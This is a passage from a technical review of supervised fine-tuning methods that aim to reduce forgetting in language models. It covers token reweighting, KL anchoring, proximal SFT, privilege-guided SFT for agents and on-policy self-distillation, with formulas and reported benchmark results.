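where n_c is the number of tokens in group c. With three groups (answers, citations and other text), each gets a third of the weight, so an answer token counts about 6.5 times as much as in SFT. DFT left the model worse at these questions than it was before training.

The improvement depends on how the tokens are grouped. On Qwen3.5-9B, groups labelled by another language model gave 85% of the improvement from correct labels. Groups based on how surprising each token was to the base model did no better than random ones, so on this data a token's difficulty is a poor guide to its importance. The method suits data with a short, easily marked answer within long standard text. It can't help when the model should learn the whole response, and a labelling model makes more mistakes when the roles are hard to tell apart by wording.

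### Weights that reinforce themselves

DFT and TALR also have a feedback problem, because raising a token's probability raises its weight, which then raises the probability further. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the entropy of DFT-trained models fell towards zero, so the models gave nearly the same answer every time. This can improve the score when a model gets one try at each problem, because its answer is less random, but it lowers the score when the model gets several tries. With eight tries per problem, Llama-3.1-8B solved 57.4% of MATH-500 after SFT and 29.6% after DFT.

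*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the loop by computing the weights with a frozen copy of the initial model. The copy also sees privileged information, which the model in training does not get. The method beat SFT and other weighting rules in most tests on mathematics and code, but those tests measure learning, not forgetting. FLOW's weights are also fixed before training, so it avoids the loop too.

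The choice of weights can also affect later training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with many objectives, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ignoring tokens below a probability threshold, which is essentially selective token masking, scored best after fine-tuning and worst after reinforcement learning. It is therefore better to compare methods after any planned second stage of training.

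### Adjusting the change after training

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that a weight of zero or more can only strengthen or weaken the push towards the demonstrated token. It can't undo something harmful that the model has already learned. Their method, SCALE, first trains a LoRA adapter with ordinary SFT, then freezes it and trains small gates that decide how strongly to apply it in each layer and at each token:

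$$u = Wh+\lambda\,\Delta W h$$

Here W is the frozen base matrix, ΔW is the adapter's change to it, h is the input and λ is the gate. A gate of 1 leaves the adapter unchanged, a gate between 0 and 1 weakens it, a negative gate reverses it and a gate above 1 amplifies it. Training the gates uses only the task data and minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. This helps if the useful parts of the adapter make the model more certain and the harmful parts make it less certain. But entropy doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, so when the model leans towards a wrong answer, lowering entropy makes the error worse.

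On mathematics, SCALE averaged 36.6% to 43.6% across three models, 1.9 to 6.1 points above DFT. But Li and colleagues trained it with 42 different gate ranges and reported the range that scored best on the test benchmarks. DFT's results involved no such selection, so SCALE's real advantage is probably smaller.

Li and colleagues' comparison of the older rules is more useful. On Qwen3-4B-Base, plain LoRA averaged 20.0% on mathematics, EAFT 19.8%, TALR 33.9% and DFT 34.7%. This is almost the reverse of what Diao and colleagues found. Li and colleagues started from pretrained models instead of instruction-tuned ones, and averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, which favours DFT because of its low entropy. On code, plain LoRA averaged 45.7% on the same model and beat every weighting rule they tried. Those rules scored between 40.0% and 44.2%.

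## Keeping predictions close to the base model on the task data

Token weights mostly change how fast training raises a demonstrated token's probability, not its final value. With enough steps, the probability approaches 1, except with InfoSFT, which stops raising it at 0.93. Anchoring changes the final value by penalizing drift from the base model on the task text. It needs only a frozen copy of the base model. Li and Hoiem's early method for image classifiers worked the same way.

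### The blended target

At one position in an answer, let p₀ be the base model's prediction, p the prediction of the model in training, and y the demonstrated token. The loss is

$$L=-\ln p(y)+\lambda\sum_v p_0(v)\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence from the base model, over every token v in the vocabulary. Its ln p₀ part doesn't depend on the weights in training, so it drops out. The rest is a sum of −ln p(v) terms, each multiplied by λp₀(v), plus an extra 1 for the demonstrated token. Dividing by 1+λ turns this into an ordinary cross-entropy against the target

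$$r(v)=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_0(v)+\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where the last factor is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Cross-entropy is lowest when p equals its target, so anchored training is SFT towards a blend of the base prediction and the demonstration. With λ = 1 and a base probability of 0.2, the target for the demonstrated token is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. The other tokens share the remaining 0.4 in the same proportions as before.

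The strength of the penalty matters a great deal, and published values of λ run from 0.001 to about 2:

| λ | Weight on the demonstration | Target when the base probability is 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

At λ = 0.05 or 0.1, the target is almost the same as in plain SFT, so a failure at those values is weak evidence against anchoring in general.

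The penalty also has no effect on the first training step, because the upward push on the demonstrated token's logit is (1 − p) − λ(p − p₀), and the second term is zero while p equals p₀. The penalty pulls the model back only after it has drifted, so a learning rate high enough to do damage in the first few steps will probably do it with or without the penalty.

### Text outside the task

The penalty can miss changes on text unlike the task data, as base KL measured on the task data missed a large change in Thai in the earlier example.

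Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a million Spanish-English sentence pairs. SFT lowered the model's average score on eight general tests from 66.8 to 55.8. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.05 raised the average only to 57.8, with almost the same translation quality as SFT. EAFT, which weights tokens by entropy, also reached 57.8. LoRA reached 61.3 and EWC 65.1, though EWC used 10,000 general instructions to estimate parameter importance. Scholz and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's weak result to the fact that it limits drift on translation inputs, where the model has to change, but not on other prompts.

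Fine-tuning also weakened abilities closely related to the task. The base model scored an average of 71.1 on requests to translate formally, switch grammatical gender, or write a shorter or longer version. It scored 32.3 after SFT and 32.1 after SFT with the KL penalty. The training prompts asked for plain translations, so the penalty never covered a request for a formal one.

Because λ was small, these numbers alone don't show whether the penalty was too weak or badly placed. In an earlier stage with a one-billion-weight Llama, the same researchers tried several strengths. Those strong enough to reduce forgetting noticeably also lowered translation quality, and for almost every one of them, some setting of EWC gave both less forgetting and better translation. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions. Penalties with λ of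 0.001 to 0.1 either left forgetting unchanged or slowed learning without restoring general ability, and the effect varied with the task.

That experiment used the reverse KL divergence, from the fine-tuned model to the base model, for which the blend formula doesn't hold. Reverse KL is large when the fine-tuned model gives high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model, as it must to learn a hard token. The forward KL described above is large when the fine-tuned model gives low probability to tokens that were likely under the base model. Two of the papers below compared the directions, and both found forward KL better.

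One remedy for the blind spot is to compute the penalty on different text. *CFA* (2026), a method for vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning, compares the fine-tuned model with the base model on a fixed set of content-free inputs and stores the base model's outputs once. Another remedy, covered in a later section, is to have the base model write the comparison text.

### Leaving the demonstrated token out

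Even on the task text, the ordinary penalty works against the lesson. Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mask the Target*, split it into two parts to show where the conflict lies. Write b for the base model's probability of the demonstrated token, p for the current one, and a backslash for a distribution from which that token has been removed and the rest rescaled to sum to one:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{b\ln\frac{b}{p}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-p}}_{\text{change in the demonstrated token}}+(1-b)\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0^{\setminus y}\,\|\,p^{\setminus y}\big)}_{\text{change among the others}}$$

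If the demonstrated token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the other tokens keep their proportions, the divergence among the others is zero, but the penalty is still 0.33, all of it for learning what the example teaches. Xu and colleagues therefore keep only the divergence among the other tokens, add it to the SFT loss with λ = 1, and call the method target-masked KL (TMKL).

The TMKL term is needed because SFT pushes each alternative down in proportion to its probability, so the most likely alternatives lose the most. Suppose the base model gave 0.2 to the demonstrated token and 0.6 and 0.2 to two others. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio between the alternatives changes from 3:1 to 1:1 and the penalty is 0.13. If it changes them to 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025, the ratio is still 3:1 and the penalty is zero. TMKL does not limit the demonstrated token's probability,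 which can rise to 1.

Xu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 2024 model, with worked mathematics solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out mathematics and on two sets of general English. These are averages of three runs:

| Method | Mathematics (3.21 before training) | Rise on WikiText | Rise on LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
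| SFT | 3.05 | 37% | 42% |
| L2 penalty | 3.03 | 32% | 35% |
| EWC | 3.01 | 28% | 31% |
| Full KL penalty, λ = 1 | 2.86 | 10% | 12% |
| TMKL, λ = 1 | 2.87 | 4% | 2% |

Most of the benefit comes from using a strong KL penalty, with or without masking. The unmasked penalty already prevented over 70% of the drift on general text, and the model learned the mathematics equally well, which suggests that the penalty doesn't seriously conflict with learning. Masking removed a further 6 to 10 points of drift here, but only 1 to 4 points in a separate ablation in the paper. EWC helped much less, though its importance estimates had to come from the task data, as they would for anyone without general data.

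SFT also did worse than both KL methods on held-out mathematics, so it was probably overfitting after three epochs at a learning rate of 5e-4. SFT with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate might have closed some of the gap. Overfitting seems less of a concern in the runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical articles. In those runs, SFT lowered task perplexity from 7.18 to 6.43 and TMKL lowered it to 6.55, so TMKL kept about five sixths of the gain. SFT raised perplexity by 18% on WikiText and 33% on LAMBADA, while TMKL left both at or slightly below their starting values. When Xu and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version, IFEval scores fell by 4.1 to 5.5 points with SFT, depending on adapter type, and by at most 0.6 with TMKL. TMKL took 18% longer to train than SFT and used 10% more memory.

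These results are far better than those on translation, probably because of the training text as well as the larger λ. Biomedical articles and worked solutions are mostly English prose, so a penalty on them covers many of the contexts found in WikiText, whereas a million sentence pairs contain nothing like a reasoning problem. Xu and colleagues also chose λ using held-out parts of WikiText and LAMBADA, although they kept the same value for the other tests and models.

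### Adding a penalty to token weights

DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, tends to drive the model to near-certainty. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a forward KL penalty with a weight of λ = 0.05, which is small but still limits this effect. In the simplest form of the combination, DFT pushes a demonstrated token's logit up by p(1 − p) and the penalty pulls it back by λ(p − p₀), where p is the token's current probability and p₀ is its probability under the base model. For a token with p₀ = 0.05, the two balance at a probability of about 0.95 instead of 1.

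Anchored SFT helped most where DFT had failed. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, averaged 31.4% on three medical tests before training. After fine-tuning on 10,000 medical questions, it averaged 33.4% with SFT, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with anchored SFT. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.5% with anchored SFT and 26.0% with DFT after training on 100,000 examples, but DFT was slightly ahead with 30,000 examples. All of these tests measure the fine-tuning task or something close to it. Zhu, Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse which abilities the model may lose, so the paper supports anchoring as a way to make learning more stable but provides little evidence about forgetting.

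Keeping a second copy of the model for the penalty raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. With LoRA, no second copy is needed, because switching off the adapter gives the base model's predictions. That version used 41 gigabytes, took 13% longer than SFT, and had an average medical score of 39.5%.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) removes tokens with high entropy and high KL from the task loss and applies the KL penalty only to those tokens. The penalty was needed because training on the remaining tokens still shifted the model's predictions at the removed positions.

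### Comparing with a recent copy

A penalty on distance from the base model pulls the model back harder as it learns more. Two methods avoid this by measuring each change from the current model instead.

Proximal SFT borrows a rule from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep an older copy of the model, p_old, and maximise the average over demonstrated tokens of

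$$\min(\rho,\;1+\epsilon),\qquad \rho=\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The formula also has a lower limit, but it has no effect when every demonstration counts as correct. Once a token's probability exceeds 1 + ε times the old copy's, its gradient is zero until the copy is refreshed. With ε = 0.28, a token at 0.05 can rise to about 0.064 between refreshes. Getting it to 0.9 takes about 12 refreshes, or nearly 100 steps if the copy is refreshed every eight. A token already at 0.9 never reaches the limit. The rule therefore slows learning on hard tokens but doesn't limit how far the model can move from the base model over many refreshes.

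Zhu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models from 2024 on long mathematics solutions. These are the average over six mathematics benchmarks and the IFEval score, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B maths | IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B maths | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 47.1 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
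| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after some SFT | 48.2 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 33.1 |

Proximal SFT kept nearly all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions and most of Llama's, but scored about a point lower on mathematics. The KL penalty kept almost none of that ability, even with λ = 0.5. This is better evidence for the blind spot than the translation result, because the penalty is no longer negligible at that strength and because prompts that ask for an answer without commas or in exactly three paragraphs are very different from mathematics problems.

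The last row shows that the protection is easily lost. A short phase of ordinary SFT before proximal SFT gave the best mathematics scores, but IFEval collapsed as it did under SFT, and the proximal training that followed did not repair it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues recommend this warm-up for its gains on the task, but it is unsuitable if the model must keep following instructions. IFEval also accounts for about four fifths of the difference between SFT and proximal SFT in Qwen's average over seven general tests, and the two methods score similarly on the other six.

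The model learns little on the task unless the copy is refreshed. With the base model as a fixed reference, Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose only from 11.3% to 13.0%. With a refresh every four steps, it reached 22.5%, slightly above SFT, and the IFEval score was still 72.1%.

Anchored Learning moves its reference in a different way. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, designed it for the task-data-only setting. It has three steps:

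1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model with ordinary SFT and freeze it.
2. Starting again from the base model, build a target at each position by mixing the current model's logits z with those of the frozen SFT copy: (1 − α)z + αz_SFT, with α = 0.5.
3. Train on the task text towards that target for five epochs, then build a new target from the updated model. Do this five times.

Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that each target is close to the current model. If the mixing uses probabilities instead of logits, the KL divergence from target to model is at most α times the divergence from the SFT copy to the model. Mixing logits raises the probability of hard tokens less. Suppose the current model gives the demonstrated token 0.01, the SFT copy gives it 0.81, and one other token has the remaining probability in both. Averaging probabilities gives the demonstrated token a target of 0.41, and averaging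 logits gives it 0.17. In their tests, mixing probabilities led to more learning and more forgetting than mixing logits.

In theory, the method still moves the model toward the SFT copy's predictions on the task text. If the model matched every probability target exactly, the remaining gap would halve each round, leaving about 3% of it after five. Any protection of general abilities therefore comes from the path training takes, which can lead to weights that give much the same predictions on the task but different ones elsewhere.

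Anchored Learning takes 1.5 to 2 times as much time and memory as SFT, so the fairest test compares it with SFT at a low learning rate of 1e-6. Wang, Sun and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on synthetic school mathematics. At each size, the two methods' task accuracies were within a point of each other, between 93% and 97%. On the 7B model, the general average fell from 67.4% to 59.2% with low-rate SFT and to 61.6% with Anchored Learning. On the 3B model it fell from 57.1% to 49.6% and 53.3%, and on the 1.5B model from 45.2% to 37.4% and 39.5%. Anchored Learning therefore kept two to four points more than low-rate SFT, but still lost four to six. The abstract reports a drop under 5%, but the relative drops in these runs were between 7% and 13%.

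### A different strength for each turn

All of these methods either apply the same strength everywhere or let the token's probability determine it. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Li, Liang and colleagues asked whether the strength should depend on what the model is being shown. They studied agents, which work through a task in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test.

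The experiments used a public Nvidia dataset of recorded trajectories of an agent fixing software to train two models with four billion parameters each. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 1,000 trajectories. Qwen3-4B-Thinking was trained on about 5,000, because the training methods showed no measurable differences with 1,000. The target test was 89 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, in which the model must fix a real bug so that the project's tests pass. A task counted as solved if any of up to three attempts worked, and some tasks got extra attempts only after a failure. Three other tests measured how well the models retained their general abilities: GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), 200 multi-turn tool-use problems from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

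For Qwen3.5-4B, the table shows the number solved on each test and the base KL per token on 120 held-out trajectories:

| Training | SWE-bench (89) | GPQA (198) | Tool use (200) | LiveCodeBench (120) | Base KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 0 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 0.073 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 0.043 |
| Proximal SFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 | 0.003 |
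| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 | 0.008 |
| Fixed strength, λ ≈ 1.9 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 0.006 |

After SFT, the model solved five more tasks on SWE-bench, which is within sampling error, and answered 18 fewer GPQA questions correctly, which is about twice the standard error of the difference. The KL penalty with λ = 0.1 nearly halved the drift from the base model but preserved no more general ability than SFT. The penalty was weak, with 91% of the target's weight on the demonstration. Proximal SFT stayed closest to the base model and fitted the demonstrations least. But its learning rate was 1e-6, a fiftieth of the rate for the other methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clipping from that of the lower learning rate.

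Li, Liang and colleagues also tried DFT, but the resulting model solved only 40 SWE-bench tasks, 14 fewer than before fine-tuning. The most predictable tokens in these trajectories are set phrases and fixed syntax, while the tokens that express decisions are often improbable, so DFT gives the decisions the least weight.

Their own method, privilege-guided SFT (PG-SFT), measures how much of a turn follows from its action. For each turn, the frozen base model scores the recorded tokens twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the action the agent is about to take. Let b be a token's probability without the hint and s its probability with it. The turn's coefficient is

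$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_t \max(s_t-b_t,\,0)}{\sum_t (1-b_t)}$$

The numerator is the total probability that the hint adds, and the denominator is the most that any hint could add, so α lies between 0 and 1. α replaces 1/(1+λ) in the blended target for every token in the turn.

For example, suppose the three tokens in a turn have probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 without the hint, and 0.95, 0.6 and 0.4 with it. The hint adds 0.05 to the first token and 0.4 to the second. The third became less likely, so it counts as zero. The total gain is 0.45 out of a possible 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.4, so α ≈ 0.32. The target for the second token is 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46, while the SFT target would be 1.

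A high α means that the base model would have written much the same text had it known the action, so the model mainly learns from the turn which action to take. If the text still surprises the base model after the hint, its unusual features probably come from the recorded agent's style, and PG-SFT mostly preserves the base model's predictions. Half of all turns had an α below 0.24, and a tenth had an α above 0.61.

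On Qwen3.5-4B, PG-SFT solved as many SWE-bench tasks as SFT and lost one question on GPQA. The results on Qwen3-4B-Thinking are stronger evidence because SFT caused larger gains and larger losses on that model. It raised the number of SWE-bench tasks solved from 18 to 31 and lowered the tool-use result from 102 to 48. PG-SFT solved 27 SWE-bench tasks and reached 110 on tool use. The KL run on this model isn't a fair comparison because it trained for only 32 steps, against 156 for SFT and PG-SFT.

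PG-SFT might work only because it pushes the model less hard on average. Li, Liang and colleagues tested this with a control that gave every token the same α of 0.35, the average over PG-SFT's training tokens, which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.9. The control had almost the same drift and fit to held-out trajectories as PG-SFT. But it solved 50 SWE-bench tasks to PG-SFT's 59, which was also fewer than the model solved before fine-tuning, and 140 GPQA questions to PG-SFT's 150. The control did better on LiveCodeBench, with 72 to PG-SFT's 61.

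Li, Liang and colleagues conclude that where the training pressure is applied matters, as well as its average strength. The SWE-bench result suggests this, but a gap of nine tasks in 89 between single runs could be partly due to chance. Averaged over the three other tests, the control solved 62.6% of the problems, PG-SFT 60.7%, the untrained model 60.6% and SFT 52.4%. Unlike in the λ = 0.1 run, the uniform KL penalty was strong enough here to preserve general abilities, but it failed to teach the task.

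The study covers two small models from related families, one kind of task and a single random seed, and it doesn't claim that less drift caused the better retention. PG-SFT also needs data with recorded actions to use as hints. A set of facts or product labels has no recorded actions, and nobody has shown what could replace them.

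## Training on answers in the model's own words

Another approach replaces the recorded answers with answers in the model's own words, whereas anchoring keeps them and limits their effect on the model. A recorded answer usually contains a lesson, such as the right drug or the right sum, in wording that could easily have been different. Suppose the model gives the answer's first word a probability of 0.02 and its own usual first word a probability of 0.6. SFT pushes up the recorded word's logit with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.4 if the answer had opened with the model's usual word, and neither word teaches the task. When the lesson is in the model's own phrasing, less of the training goes into wording, so the same lesson should cause less drift.

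### Rewriting the answers before training

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let the base model do the rephrasing:

1. Give the base model the prompt and the recorded answer, as a reference, and ask it for a response of its own.
2. Check the new response. For mathematics, a script compares its final answer with the recorded one. If they differ, the recorded answer stays in the training set.
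3. Run SFT on the resulting answers.

They tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on examples of function calls raised the model's accuracy on them from 19.6% to 34.8% with the recorded answers and to 36.6% with the rewritten ones. Its score on school mathematics fell from 29.4% to 21.5% with the recorded answers but only to 29.1% with the rewritten ones. In separate runs, they trained the model on school mathematics and on code. Of the three tasks, school mathematics harmed open-ended answers the most. The share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 66.0% to 23.4% after training on the recorded solutions, but was 66.7% after training on the rewritten ones. The recorded solutions are terse, so the model had probably learned to be terse everywhere.

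Rewriting didn't always help this much. Training on code cut the score on function calls from 19.6% to 3.6% with the recorded answers and to 8.0% with the rewritten ones. The check in step 2 also keeps the original wording when the model cannot restate the answer correctly, so the hardest examples retain their unfamiliar phrasing. The rewritten text comes from the base model, so it matches the model's own phrasing less and less as training changes the weights.

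### Learning from a copy that has the answer

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid this last problem by having the model write new text at every training step. They call their method self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, the name Yang and colleagues had already given to rewriting, so "on-policy self-distillation" is a clearer name for it. Each step works like this:

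1. The model in training, called the student, answers the prompt x without help. Call its answer ŷ.
2. A second copy, the teacher, has the recorded answer y in its prompt, with a request to respond in its own way. It generates nothing. It only computes next-token probabilities at every position of ŷ.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's.

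With θ for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with this direction of KL but found that the opposite direction, from teacher to student, worked best in practice. The push on each token's logit is then q − p, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. If the student's answer reaches the name of a drug, and the student gives the right name a probability of 0.1 while the teacher gives it 0.8, the push on that name is 0.7. If both give 0.5 to the word "usually" a little earlier, the push on that word is zero, whereas SFT would push up whichever word the recorded answer used. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where knowing the answer changes the prediction.

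This works only if the model can use an answer in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems on its own and 100% with the recorded answer in its prompt. With the recorded answer, its responses had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the base model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

The method needs no general data, reward or outside model, so it fits the task-data-only setting. Its training data is offline, but the student has to generate an answer for every example in every epoch. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. The method is harder still to apply to agents that work in turns, because outside software would have to respond to the actions the student chose, and the recorded data contains no such responses.

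They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. One baseline, here called "SFT, then repair", follows SFT with training that restores the base model's behaviour on general prompts, so it uses data from outside the task. DFT is the method that weights each token by its probability. General ability is the average of six tests, and all scores are percentages:

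| Method | Chemistry | General | Tool use | General | Medicine | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 36.2 | 64.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

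On-policy self-distillation had the best task score on all three tasks and lost at most one point of general ability on average. The loss on IFEval was larger after training on chemistry, where the score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, but SFT lowered it to 35.3%.

The SFT baseline is probably weaker than it had to be. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by task score alone, and the lowest learning rate they tried was 5e-6. Sabbaghi and colleagues used the same model and chemistry questions, and one of their SFT runs scored 69.6% on the task while averaging at least 72% on three general tests, including IFEval. If its IFEval score had been as low as 35.3%, it would have had to average over 90% on the other two.

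*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisits four other comparisons between SFT and on-policy distillation. Tuning SFT properly raised its scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points, about the size of the 4.0 to 7.4 point lead over SFT that Shenfeld and colleagues reported. Three of the four reruns tuned SFT on the same benchmarks they reported, which inflates its scores. Still, the lead in task scores could shrink considerably against a well-tuned baseline.

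### Why the text has to be fresh

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the student on answers that the teacher had written in advance, which is close to Yang and colleagues' rewriting. On tool use, this beat SFT on the recorded answers but did not match the on-policy method, even when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Sampling answers from the student as it trains therefore seems to help in itself.

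Chen and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average loss on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and REINFORCE is an older algorithm without that comparison. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the loss elsewhere, in points:

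| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
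| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways: it penalises drift from the base model (the KL penalty), it weights each answer by how well it did against the others, and it trains on answers that the current model has just written. Removing the KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare answers, also forgot little, although they usually learned less. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE is essentially SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew at every step. Training on the current model's own answers is therefore the main reason for the low forgetting.

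Two experiments kept the SFT loss and changed only the data. SFT on answers that GRPO had generated during training caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. SFT on correct answers that the model regenerated at the start of each epoch matched or beat the task accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Anyone whose task data has final answers that a script can check can use this second method, and generating answers once per epoch is simpler than generating them at every step.

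Training on answers that the model wrote only once, before training, was not enough to prevent forgetting. A one-billion-weight Llama lost about six points more on other tasks when trained on its own correct answers to MMLU than when trained on a larger model's. Those runs used a very high learning rate, 1e-4. Lowering it to 1e-5 reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same task score even after ten epochs. This result is evidence against rewriting the answers once and training on them for several epochs.

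Training on fresh samples from the current model, with none filtered out, leaves the model unchanged on average. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.7, then 70% of its samples contain that token and push its logit up by 0.3. The other 30% push it down by 0.7, and the two effects cancel. The model therefore moves only where a check rejects an answer or a teacher model gives different probabilities. A fixed set of samples loses this balance over repeated epochs, because it has only one or a few continuations for each context and training pushes the model towards producing only those.

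Training on text the model has just generated, known as on-policy training, has limits too. Chen and colleagues built a toy model with one probability peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training on outside samples took probability away from the old peak, while on-policy training moved the new-task peak towards its target and left the old one unchanged. When they moved the target further away, on-policy training also caused forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) extends this kind of model to on-policy self-distillation and treats the recorded answer as shifting the teacher's balance between old and new behaviour.

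### Tasks that the base model cannot start on

A model that knows almost nothing about a subject writes mostly wrong answers, and the teacher then has to judge text that went wrong early. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 400 questions and short answers about news from after the models' training. They trained on paraphrases and tested on the original wording. They also tried a method of their own, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). General ability is the average of five tests:

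| Model | General before | SFT, news | SFT, general | On-policy, news | On-policy, general | GCD, news | GCD, general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.4 | 36.8 | 57.4 | 10.3 | 59.7 | 38.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.0 | 35.5 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 48.3 | 60.5 | 5.8 | 65.1 | 45.8 | 61.9 |

On-policy self-distillation preserved the most general ability but produced very little learning, and trying five or six learning rates helped only marginally. Its better retention is therefore weak evidence for the method.

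Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with new facts. Their model answered 89% of questions about natural disasters in 2025 correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. Their teacher's prompt contained the whole encyclopedia article as well as the answer, and each article came with about 100 questions. When the prompt contained only the article, the model scored 75%. A single short answer per fact gives the teacher much less information, which probably explains most of the difference between the findings.

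Self-distillation also works less well with small models, because they are worse at using an answer in their prompt. On chemistry, on-policy self-distillation did worse than SFT with a three-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with seven billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in models with three billion weights or fewer. Its remedy is to train the small model on a larger model's output first, which needs an outside model and can itself damage general knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it did not already do so.

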